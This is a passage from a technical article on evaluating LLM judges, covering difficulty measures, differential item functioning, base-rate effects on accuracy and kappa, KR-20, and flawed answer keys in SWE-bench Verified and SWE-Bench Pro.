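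Most seriously, the hard set omits responses on which all five checkers made the same mistake. Suppose the five wrongly accept 100 responses unanimously and split three to two on another 50 incorrect ones. The hard set can include the 50 but none of the 100, even though a majority vote could never correct those 100 errors. To find them, a tester has to ask people to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the split ones.

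## Domain and specialization tags as a stand-in for difficulty

Unlike every measure so far, a tag doesn't require people or models to attempt the questions. Someone labels a question "organic chemistry", "grade 8" or "needs an expert", and the tester treats the label as a sign of how hard the question is.

Subject tags usually come from whoever wrote or collected the questions. For Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote 2,500 questions under eight headings, from mathematics (41%) to engineering (4%). Education-level tags come from an exam or a curriculum and describe when students learn a topic, which may not match how hard it is for a model. An "expert" tag is often just the question writer's opinion.

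Tags take almost no effort to obtain, and they exist before any model has run, so a judge's errors can't influence them. They also match how people decide where to use a judge. A hospital knows that its questions are medical, but not what share of models would solve them. If its questions resemble the medical questions in the validation set, the judge's accuracy on those is the figure the hospital needs, whatever explains it. But that figure doesn't show that medicine itself causes the judge's errors, and it may not hold for medical questions of a different difficulty.

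### What a tag mixes together

Questions with the same tag can differ widely in difficulty. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the answers of 29 language models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The median difficulty was 1.65 for engineering and about 0.10 for both computer science and the humanities, but individual questions ranged from −2.06 to 5.67. Subject tags accounted for only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of which models solved which questions, so they are a very weak guide to difficulty on this benchmark. They may be a better guide on other benchmarks, because Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could already answer, which probably narrowed the differences between subjects.

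Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the tags don't correspond to separate abilities. Their main evidence is an index of how far one general ability explains the results, which was 0.998. The 3.5% is better evidence, because they calculated the index from a model that assumes a single ability. With 428 questions, the index would also be about 0.98 even if each question had only a weak correlation of 0.3 with that ability.

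A difference in answer format can also look like a difference between domains. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tested four judges on four benchmarks by rewording or reformatting the responses and checking whether the judges still gave the expected score. The judges did worse on student essays than on two sets of safety questions. They had to give a yes or no on the safety questions and a score from 1 to 6 on the essays, and Dev and colleagues think the scale is the likely reason for the gap. The judges' essay scores were off by less than half a point on average. Each test also used only ten essays, so the lowest result for paraphrased essays, 40%, means four out of ten.

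Some of the errors counted under a subject tag come from flawed questions or answer keys. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports GPT-5.2's results on a physics test translated into English. On one question, which 87% of students answered correctly, a flaw in the translation led the model to the wrong answer in 97% of its attempts. A tester who grouped questions by subject would count these errors as failures in physics.

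The base rate can also differ between domains. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The raters had accepted 72% of the answers, and the judge's TPR was 0.85 and its TNR 0.97. At the same TPR and TNR, agreement would have been about 93% if the raters had accepted only 28% of the answers.

### A domain gap without a domain effect

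Suppose a judge is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, in every domain. If 80% of the medical questions but only 20% of the history questions are hard, its accuracy is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

The judge appears to be 18 points worse at medicine, although the subject doesn't affect its performance. The gap is the difference in the share of hard questions (60 points) times the drop in performance from easy to hard questions (0.3).

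A difference in the share of hard questions can also hide a real difference between domains. A judge might score 90% on easy history questions and 60% on hard ones, and 10 points lower on medical questions at each level. If 50% of the history questions and 20% of the medical questions were hard, it would score 75% on history and 74% on medicine overall.

The remedy is to report the judge's accuracy separately for each combination of domain and difficulty: easy medical, hard medical, easy history and hard history. In the original example, the tester would find 90% accuracy on easy questions and 60% on hard ones in both domains. If readers want one figure per domain, the tester can use the same mix of easy and hard questions in every domain. With half the questions easy and half hard, both domains score 75%.

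Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of domain and difficulty group takes many questions. Measuring an accuracy of about 75% with a standard error of 5 points requires 75 questions, so eight domains and four difficulty groups require 2,400. The 428 questions that Sharma and colleagues analysed would average about 13 per combination, and their 18 engineering questions would average only four or five. A logistic regression with one term for each domain and one for each difficulty group needs fewer questions because it estimates 11 numbers instead of 32, but it assumes that a domain changes the odds of a correct verdict by the same factor at every level of difficulty.

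Crossing also works only as well as the difficulty measure. Suppose three people attempt each question and, as in the earlier example, 21.6% of questions land in the wrong difficulty group. Then 94% of the medical questions labelled hard really are hard, but only 48% of the history questions labelled hard are. The judge therefore scores 62% on the medical ones and 76% on the history ones. The easy group shows the same gap, so 14 of the 18 points remain after the correction. With 25 people per question, about 2 points would remain. A domain gap that persists within difficulty groups is therefore weak evidence of a domain effect unless the groups are accurate.

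### Measuring specialization

Instead of relying on an "expert" tag, a tester can measure how much a question depends on specialist knowledge. If $p_E(x)$ is the share of experts in the field who answer question $x$ correctly, and $p_N(x)$ the share of skilled people from outside it, the specialization of the question is

$$S(x) = p_E(x) - p_N(x)$$

A question that 90% of experts and 30% of outsiders can answer has a specialization of 0.6, although it is easy for experts. A question that only 20% of either group can answer is hard but has a specialization of zero.

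Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, and both non-experts and other experts then tried to answer them. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, experts with PhDs in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Highly skilled non-experts got 34%, even with more than 30 minutes of unrestricted web access.

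Experts answered 65% of GPQA's questions correctly and non-experts 34%, but guessing makes this 31-point gap look smaller than it is. The questions have four options, so if people who don't know an answer guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%, a gap of 41 points.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* reports the 65% and 34% rates as figures for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The makers chose these questions for difficulty and quality, which can change both rates, so figures for the full set may not apply to the subset.

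The gap between expert and non-expert accuracy is more useful for comparing whole subjects than single questions. With two experts and three non-experts per question, its standard error for one question can be as high as 46 percentage points. The gap also measures how specialized a question is for people, and the same question may not be specialized for a judge trained on the textbooks, as the results on the medical licensing exam suggest.

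### Judges compared with subject experts

Specialist fields often have no answer key, so researchers measure how often a model judge agrees with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), dietitians and clinical psychologists chose the better of two responses in their own fields. Model judges agreed with them 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from choosing at random.

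Experts can disagree with each other about as often as an AI judge disagrees with them. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The sample is only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's agreement is 54% to 80%. Still, a low agreement figure means little unless the study also reports how often the experts agree with each other.

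Agreement also varies widely within one field, depending on what the experts assess. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) assigned three legal experts to each of three criteria, with 50 mediation cases per criterion. It reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. For the parties' satisfaction, kappa was 0.34 between experts and 0.23 to 0.36 between models and experts. For litigation risk, it was 0.61 between experts and about as high between models and experts.

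*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows why this happens. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 model judges graded the same 15 exam answers. They agreed well where the grading rules settled the matter. But where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgment, the examiners split two to one, and 22 of the 26 models came close to the majority's scores. If a tester used those majority scores as the answer key, most of the models would look accurate on a point that the experts dispute.

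Medicine shows a similar pattern. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies and finds agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as extracting information, but 0.64 to 0.79 on summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, models agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison across three domains, where what the judge had to assess mattered more than the domain. The correlation between models and people was 85–92% of the correlation between people for task quality, but only 49–66% for subjective criteria.

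Other results are less favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades for answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the human assessments. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) cites kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 for 21 finance tasks as evidence that its judges match professionals, but labels them as agreement between annotators, so they may show only that the three professionals agreed with each other.

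These comparisons don't separate the field from the difficulty of the questions. Most cover a single field, and the dietitians and psychologists worked on different tasks, so the 4-point difference between them could come from difficulty, wording or chance. A better study would test one judge in several fields, with an answer key and questions of matched difficulty. Matching difficulty is hard because solve rates from different groups of people aren't comparable, as with the calculus and statistics problems in the Korean exam. The same people would have to attempt the questions from every field.

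### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group of solvers than for another group of equal ability. Exam makers use DIF to find unfair questions, such as a mathematics problem whose wording confuses students who are good at mathematics but weaker in the language.

The Mantel–Haenszel method sorts solvers into bands by their scores on the test and compares the two groups within each band. In band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of people in one group who got the question right and wrong, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the same numbers for the other group, and $N_s$ the total. The common odds ratio is

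$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

A ratio of 1 means no DIF, and the logarithm of the ratio gives the size of the effect in logits. The Educational Testing Service, a large US exam organisation, classes DIF as moderate to large at 0.64 logits or more, according to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*. A shift of 0.64 logits would raise a 50% chance of success to 65%.

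Logistic regression is an alternative that doesn't need bands:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 RG$$

Here $R$ is the solver's score on the other questions and $G$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. A non-zero $\beta_2$ means the groups differ at equal ability, and a non-zero $\beta_3$ means the difference changes with ability.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applied both methods to answers from students and six chatbots. The regression flagged 10 of 22 questions on a school chemistry test and 10 of 40 on a university entrance exam. On a chemistry question about conservation of mass, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot attempts were correct. On one about gas volumes, the figures were 78% and 37%. Both questions are tagged "chemistry", and ranking them by the students' solve rates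 would give the wrong order for the chatbots.

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. The regression then flagged nothing on the entrance exam and only a few chemistry questions, mostly ones that measured overall ability poorly. The Mantel–Haenszel method raised more false alarms. The two methods disagreed about which group had the advantage on all 20 questions that both flagged with the real chatbots. The Mantel–Haenszel labels are probably reversed, since students answered correctly more often than chatbots on every chemistry question labelled as favouring chatbots.

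The false-alarm check used different students, so it doesn't account for repeated runs of the same model. The chatbot group consisted of 20 runs from each of six models, so one model's quirk can count 20 times, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The same idea can show whether a gap between two versions of a benchmark comes from a few questions or from all of them. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, on translated questions. They fitted a Rasch scale for each language and aligned the scales using the questions with the most stable difficulty ranks. Even after this correction for overall difficulty, some questions became harder or easier in translation, a difference that grouping results by language would hide. Among the 250 mathematics questions, the standard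 deviation of a question's difficulty rank across languages ranged from about 3 places to 92.

A question flagged for differential item functioning (DIF) isn't necessarily bad. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) examined 42,180 school test questions and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to small topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, when someone tests a judge, several flagged questions on one topic could be a sign of a real domain effect.

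To apply DIF to judges, a tester can treat each judge as a test taker and each response as a question. The tester could compare general-purpose judges with medically trained ones, matched on their accuracy over the other responses. If the general-purpose judges do worse on medical responses than their matched counterparts, difficulty alone can't explain the gap, because both groups judged the same responses. This method needs many different judges, not just repeated runs of a few models. Medically specialized judges are still uncommon and appear in only 6 of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review.

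With a single judge, the tester can use the Mantel–Haenszel formula to compare groups of questions instead of groups of solvers. This tests for a domain effect at equal difficulty, though it is no longer DIF in the strict sense. In the medicine and history example, the overall odds of a correct verdict are 5.25 for history and 1.94 for medicine, a ratio of 2.7. In both domains, the odds are 9 for easy questions and 1.5 for hard ones, so the common odds ratio is 1.

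## Whether the measures agree, and whether hard to solve means hard to judge

A tester with exam results, model results and subject tags for one validation set can sort the questions into difficulty groups in several ways. The choice of method would hardly matter if every method put the same questions in the hard group.

The choice of measure does seem to matter. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of seven measures on four sets of questions, ranging from school science to college science and trivia. Six of the measures describe the question or its answer: school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, the kind of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), the number of words in the question, the number of characters in the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh, minimum description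 length, is based on how much probability small models give to the correct answer, averaged over versions trained on more and more examples.

No set of questions had all seven measures, and the rank correlations between the available measures were fairly low. Even so, Llama-2-70B was less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones under nearly every measure. Two measures can each predict a model's mistakes and still disagree about which questions are hard, because one may give high scores to long-winded questions and the other to questions that need college chemistry. A judge's accuracy could also fall under both measures, with mostly different questions causing each drop.

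### The correlations

Kordi and colleagues compared their IRT scale, fitted to results from thousands of leaderboard models, with measures of the same kind. The highest rank correlations were 0.56 for answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Neither measure correlated as strongly with IRT difficulty in the other datasets. The correlation for reasoning steps was −0.08 in MATH, and most of the measures had either no correlation or a negative one in MMLU-Pro.

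In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a result in between. They fitted a Rasch model to 35 language models' answers to 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems labelled by difficulty level. IRT difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.34 with these levels. The models' error rate gave the same correlation, as expected with a Rasch fit. A scale fitted to 11 Qwen models alone had a slightly lower correlation of 0.28.

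The last column below converts each correlation into the share of questions in one measure's hardest quarter that are also in the other's. Chance would give 25%. The conversion assumes that the two measures follow a joint normal distribution, so it is only approximate for measures such as step counts.

| Questions | Measure compared with IRT difficulty | Rank correlation | Overlap of hardest quarters |
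|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer length | 0.56 | 53% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 0.49 | 49% |
| DeepMath | Difficulty level | 0.34 | 41% |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 | 22% |
| MuSR (reasoning over long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer length | −0.28 | 14% |

Even in the top row, about half of the questions in one hard group are missing from the other.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things difficult. That may be true, but these correlations are weak evidence for it, because nobody timed or scored people on the questions. A count of characters or steps is a guess about human difficulty, and it may be a poor one. The DeepMath levels may be even further from human experience. They follow a scale from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), a mathematics education site, and *RIDE* notes that some datasets use language models to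 assign such levels automatically. In the Korean exam, real students' error rates accounted for 27% of the variation in model accuracy without reasoning. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, higher than most of the correlations in the table.

Qu and colleagues report better agreement. They fitted a two-parameter model to the answers of 140 language models on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems that people had sorted into five levels. The median estimated difficulty generally rose with the level, with a few exceptions, such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra.

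Medians can make agreement look closer than it is. The estimates within a level were more spread out at higher levels, so some level 5 problems may be easier for models than many level 3 problems. With 100 problems per level, the medians would rise between most levels even if the correlation were only 0.34. The MATH-500 result is therefore compatible with the DeepMath result, which shows much weaker agreement.

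### What could reconcile the results

A narrow range of difficulty is part of the explanation. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) covers 360 problems from the Putnam Competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, all at levels 7, 8 or 9 of the AoPS scale. In absolute value, the levels correlated at 0.80 with the contestants' scores, but below 0.10 with the accuracy of six language models, the length of their solutions or the probabilities they gave to their own words. On two benchmarks with a wider range of levels, several of these model measures correlated with level at about 0.35 to 0.40.

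A narrower range lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes. If the standard deviation of the levels shrinks to a fraction $u$ of what it was, and the relationship is otherwise the same straight line with the same scatter, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The standard deviation is 2.58 for problems spread evenly over levels 1 to 9 and 0.82 for levels 7 to 9, so the ratio $u$ is about 0.32. That reduces a correlation of 0.40 to 0.14. The narrower range of levels can therefore explain most of the drop in the model figures. It can't explain the gap between models and people, because both were given the same 360 problems and the people's scores still followed the levels closely.

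Noise accounts for some of that gap. Each model attempted each problem once, and one right or wrong answer is a poor estimate of a model's chance of solving it. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences, and noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of that share. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem averages 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across problems. The real variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance of single results is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the reliability is 0.19. A true correlation of 0.80 would then appear as 0.35.

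Helzerman and colleagues also used a model to grade the solutions, and it agrees with human graders 86% of the time. Random errors at that rate would lower the 0.35 to about 0.24, still well above the observed figure, so these six models probably do differ from the contestants in which problems they find hard. However, none of the six is a reasoning model, and four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current judges. Some of the 0.80 may also come from how the contest is run. If setters put harder problems later in the contest and contestants run out of time, late problems get low scores for both reasons.

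Noise can't explain the low correlations that Kordi and colleagues found, because thousands of models answered each question. A narrow range of difficulty may have contributed to the low correlations for MATH. The leaderboard they used includes only the 1,324 test problems at the highest of the five levels, whereas MATH-500 covers all five. But the correlation for answer length still reached 0.56 within that narrow set, so range doesn't fully explain the low correlations there. METR's tasks cover a much wider range, taking humans from seconds to many hours, and human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in AI success rates, a correlation of about 0.9 in strength.

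Coarse labels lower correlations only moderately. Replacing a bell-shaped difficulty score with three equal-sized levels lowers its correlation with any other measure by about 11%. Using two levels, such as high school and college, lowers it by about 20%, which could turn 0.50 into 0.40. When a two- or three-level label has almost no correlation with model difficulty, a more likely explanation than coarseness is that the label measures something else or that many questions are mislabeled.

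### Solving and checking

All of these measures concern solving, whereas a judge starts with a response in front of it.

Suppose a question lists 40 numbers and asks for a selection that adds up to a given total. There are about 1.1 trillion possible selections, so finding one that works can take a lot of work. Checking a proposed selection takes at most 39 additions. But if the response claims that no selection works, checking that claim may require a search as long as the original one. How hard the question is to judge therefore depends on the answer given.

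Binary search is the opposite case, easy to solve but hard to judge. It finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that remains, and programming students learn to write it early. One common version finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum can become too large to store once the list has more than about a billion entries, and the program fails. Because the line looks right and the code passes every test on a short list, a judge could easily make the mistake of accepting it, even though almost every solver gets the question right.

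A difficulty scale based on solving can therefore hide a judge's worst errors. Suppose a judge rejects 95% of responses whose errors are easy to see and 40% of those whose errors are well hidden. If 30% of the incorrect responses have hidden errors, among easy and hard questions alike, the TNR is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.785$$

in both groups. The tester sees no decline at all. This may be one reason why Zhou and colleagues found no clear trend in TNR across pass-rate groups but a strong effect of the model that wrote the response.

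An appendix to *RIDE* allows a rough comparison of solving and judging on questions with an answer key. Two models, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged solutions to 2,000 mathematics problems without seeing the correct answers. The TNRs below are calculated from the reported precision, recall and accuracy.

| Judge | Responder | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.97 |
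| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 3 12B | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemma 3 12B | 0.54 | 0.93 |

A judge that solves each problem and compares answers has a TPR equal to its own solve rate. An earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 86% of the DeepMath problems. The problems judged here are almost certainly the same ones, because the responders' implied accuracy matches their accuracy on the DeepMath set. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted only 62% and 54% of the correct solutions. Inability to solve the problems can hardly explain so many rejections, unless DeepSeek-V3.2 was much worse at solving them than the earlier version.

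*RIDE* suggests that some solutions reach the right answer despite minor errors. If so, part of the shortfall comes from a disagreement about what counts as correct. The answer key covers only the final answer, so a judge that rejects a solution for its flawed derivation is marked wrong if the final answer is right. Solve rates don't measure how often this happens. The comparison is imperfect because it involves two versions of DeepSeek, and V3.2 judged without extended reasoning, but the gap is large.

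### What human and model judges find hard

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tried to measure the difficulty of judging itself. They used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people, three of them experts, had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries on the same scales.

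They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which extends the Rasch model from right and wrong answers to ratings. Suppose rater $r$ is choosing between two neighbouring ratings, $c$ and $c+1$, for summary $i$ on dimension $d$ (coherence, for example). The chance of the higher rating is

$$P(\text{higher}) = \sigma\big(q_i - s_r - k_d - t_c\big)$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the summary, $s_r$ the strictness of the rater, $k_d$ how hard it is to get a high rating on that dimension, and $t_c$ the size of the step from $c$ to $c+1$. Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the human and the model ratings.

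The fitted model gives an expected rating $\hat{y}_{rid}$ for every rater. A summary's "residual hardness" on one dimension is the average distance between the actual and expected ratings over a group of raters $R$:

$$H_{id} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} |y_{rid} - \hat{y}_{rid}|$$

Suppose the model predicts ratings of 4.2, 3.8 and 3.6 from three raters, who give 5, 4 and 2. The distances are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.6, so the hardness, which is their average, is 0.87. A bad summary isn't hard in this sense if everyone rates it as low as the model predicts. The measure also misses errors that all the raters share, because the fit treats a shared error as part of the summary's quality.

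People and models agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of 0.37. They agreed less on which ratings were hard, with a correlation of 0.15 and a rank correlation of 0.09. When Cong and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the three experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but stayed at 0.09 for hardness.

These two correlations are not quite comparable. A quality estimate uses 32 human ratings per summary, from eight people on four dimensions, while a hardness value uses eight ratings, or three when only the experts are included. Noise therefore lowers the hardness correlation more. When Cong and colleagues averaged hardness over the four dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.28, as one would expect if noise were part of the cause.

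The differences between dimensions are better evidence because each percentage averages over 1,600 summaries. "Hard" here means above the median hardness for that group of raters.

| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

To rate consistency, a judge has to check each claim against the article, and Cong and colleagues think small models may struggle with this. Coherence depends more on taste, and people may judge it by different standards. Simple features of the article and summary, such as length and the number of digits, partly predicted which cases were easy for people and hard for models, with an AUROC of 0.63.

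A 2026 meta-analysis of automatic short-answer scoring, in which models grade students' brief written answers, found a similar result. How well human raters agreed on a question did not predict how well models agreed with the human scores. Testers therefore can't safely use disagreement between people to predict how hard a question will be for a model judge.

Both studies concern graded quality, where the standard is other people's ratings, and a summary that splits raters may have no right score. A derivation, however, can be wrong even if every rater likes it, and an answer key can show that. For questions with a key, a tester can measure judging difficulty more directly, as the share of judges, excluding the one under test, that give the wrong verdict on a response.

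### Trying a second measure

Because the measures agree so loosely, a breakdown seen under one is evidence only about that measure until it also appears under another. If a second measure is already available, checking takes little work, because the tester can regroup the same verdicts without running the judge again.

However, a pattern that reappears only weakly under a second difficulty measure can mislead. Suppose a validation set has 400 questions with the same number of correct responses each, and the judge's TPR depends only on whether a question is in the hardest quarter by model pass rate. If the pass rate has a rank correlation of 0.34 with the human solve rate, about 41 of the 100 questions in that quarter are also in the hardest quarter by human solve rate.

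| | Hardest quarter for people | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter for models | 41 questions, TPR 0.60 | 59 questions, TPR 0.60 |
| Other questions | 59 questions, TPR 0.90 | 241 questions, TPR 0.90 |

The judge's TPR falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when questions are grouped by pass rate, and from 0.84 to 0.78 when they are grouped by human solve rate. The 6-point drop comes entirely from questions that are hard for both models and people. The judge does badly on the 59 questions that only models find hard, and no worse than usual on the 59 that only people find hard. A tester who saw only the totals might wrongly report that the judge does slightly worse on questions because they are hard for people.

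## Base rates, wrong answer keys and small groups

However difficulty is measured, a judge can seem to fail on hard questions even if it is just as good on them as on easy ones. Fewer responses to hard questions are correct, which alone changes several common measures of the judge's performance. Groups of hard questions also tend to have more errors in the answer key and a different mix of responders.

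### Fewer correct responses

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 on every question. The columns below differ only in the base rate.

| Measure | 90% correct | 50% correct | 20% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Precision (share of accepted responses that are correct) | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Share of rejected responses that are incorrect | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
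| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between verdict and correctness | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Accuracy is an average of TPR and TNR, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect responses. This judge is better at accepting correct responses than at rejecting incorrect ones, so its accuracy falls as incorrect responses become more common. A strict judge with the two rates reversed would seem to improve, with accuracy rising from 72% when most responses are correct to 86% when few are. Kappa and the correlation are highest when about half the responses are correct, so a tester who used either would conclude that the judge works best on questions of medium difficulty.

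TPR, TNR, balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on the base rate, because they treat correct and incorrect responses separately. They can still change if the hard group's incorrect responses contain different kinds of mistakes, such as subtler ones.

Precision matters to users despite its dependence on the base rate. At a base rate of 20%, 57% of the responses that this judge accepts are wrong, and anyone relying on it needs to know that. For a base rate $\pi$,

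$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

To compare the judge across difficulty groups, a tester can put each group's TPR and TNR into this formula, using the same $\pi$ for every group. To tell users what to expect, the tester should use the base rate of the questions those users will ask.

Balanced sampling of responses, as used by Zhou and colleagues, helps but can't always equalise the base rate. When a model had fewer than four correct responses to a question, they kept those and filled the remaining places with incorrect ones. The base rate therefore still falls on the hardest questions, and the plain accuracy of a judge like the one above would fall with it.

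### A narrow range of quality

When judges give scores instead of verdicts, testers often report how well the scores correlate with quality. A narrow range of quality lowers that correlation, as a narrow range of difficulty did for the Putnam problems. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of a response plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 across the validation set, the correlation is $2/\sqrt{2^2+1^2}$, or 0.89. In a hard group where nearly all responses are poor, quality might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the correlation would then be 0.45, even though the judge's errors are the same size.

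Reliability falls for the same reason, from 0.8 in the full set to 0.2 in the hard group.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates this with a coefficient called KR-20. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, read short science answers and decided whether each contained the ten points on a checklist. KR-20 measures how consistently the points rank the answers:

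$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of points, $p_j$ is the share of answers that receive a yes on point $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. If answers that contain one point tend to contain the others, the total scores vary more and the coefficient rises towards 1.

Zhu then simulated judges with different error rates on sets of answers with different spreads. A spread of 0.8 means the expected share of points in an answer ranges from 10% to 90%, and a spread of 0 means it is 50% for every answer.

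| Spread of the answers | No judge errors | 4.72% errors (the real judge's rate) | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

A judge that gets a fifth of the points wrong has a KR-20 of 0.46 on the set with the widest spread, while a perfect judge has a KR-20 of 0.37 on a set with half that spread. We can therefore learn little about the judge by comparing KR-20 between an easy and a hard group unless the two groups have similar spreads.

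Zhu recommends also computing KR-20 from the answer key, which gives the value an error-free judge would have produced. For the real answers, it was 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the key. The match was this close partly by luck. If the judge's errors had been independent, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.47, but it tended to make several errors on the same answer, which raises KR-20 in the same way as real differences in quality. The study used one judge and artificial answers, but the effect of spread follows from the formula and applies to any judge.

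### Wrong answer keys where models fail

When the answer key is wrong, a tester marks correct responses as failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions have a wrong key, and the models in a panel can't solve 10% of the remaining questions. If no model happens to give the key's wrong answer, 14.5% of all questions will look unsolved, and about a third of those will have a wrong key. If a stronger panel fails on only 2% of the sound questions, 72% of the questions that look unsolved will have a wrong key. As models improve, questions with wrong keys can therefore make up most of the hardest group.

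SWE-bench Verified had a similar problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

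The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it can't show how common flaws are among the rest. But a hard group made up of these 138 problems would consist mostly of flawed ones. A flawed task can also look easy if a model has memorised the expected solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of information from its training data.

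The recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, while engineers found 34.1%. Some tasks had the opposite flaw, with tests so incomplete that they pass unfinished solutions. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent review put it at 4.1%. Pass rates make such tasks look easier than they are.

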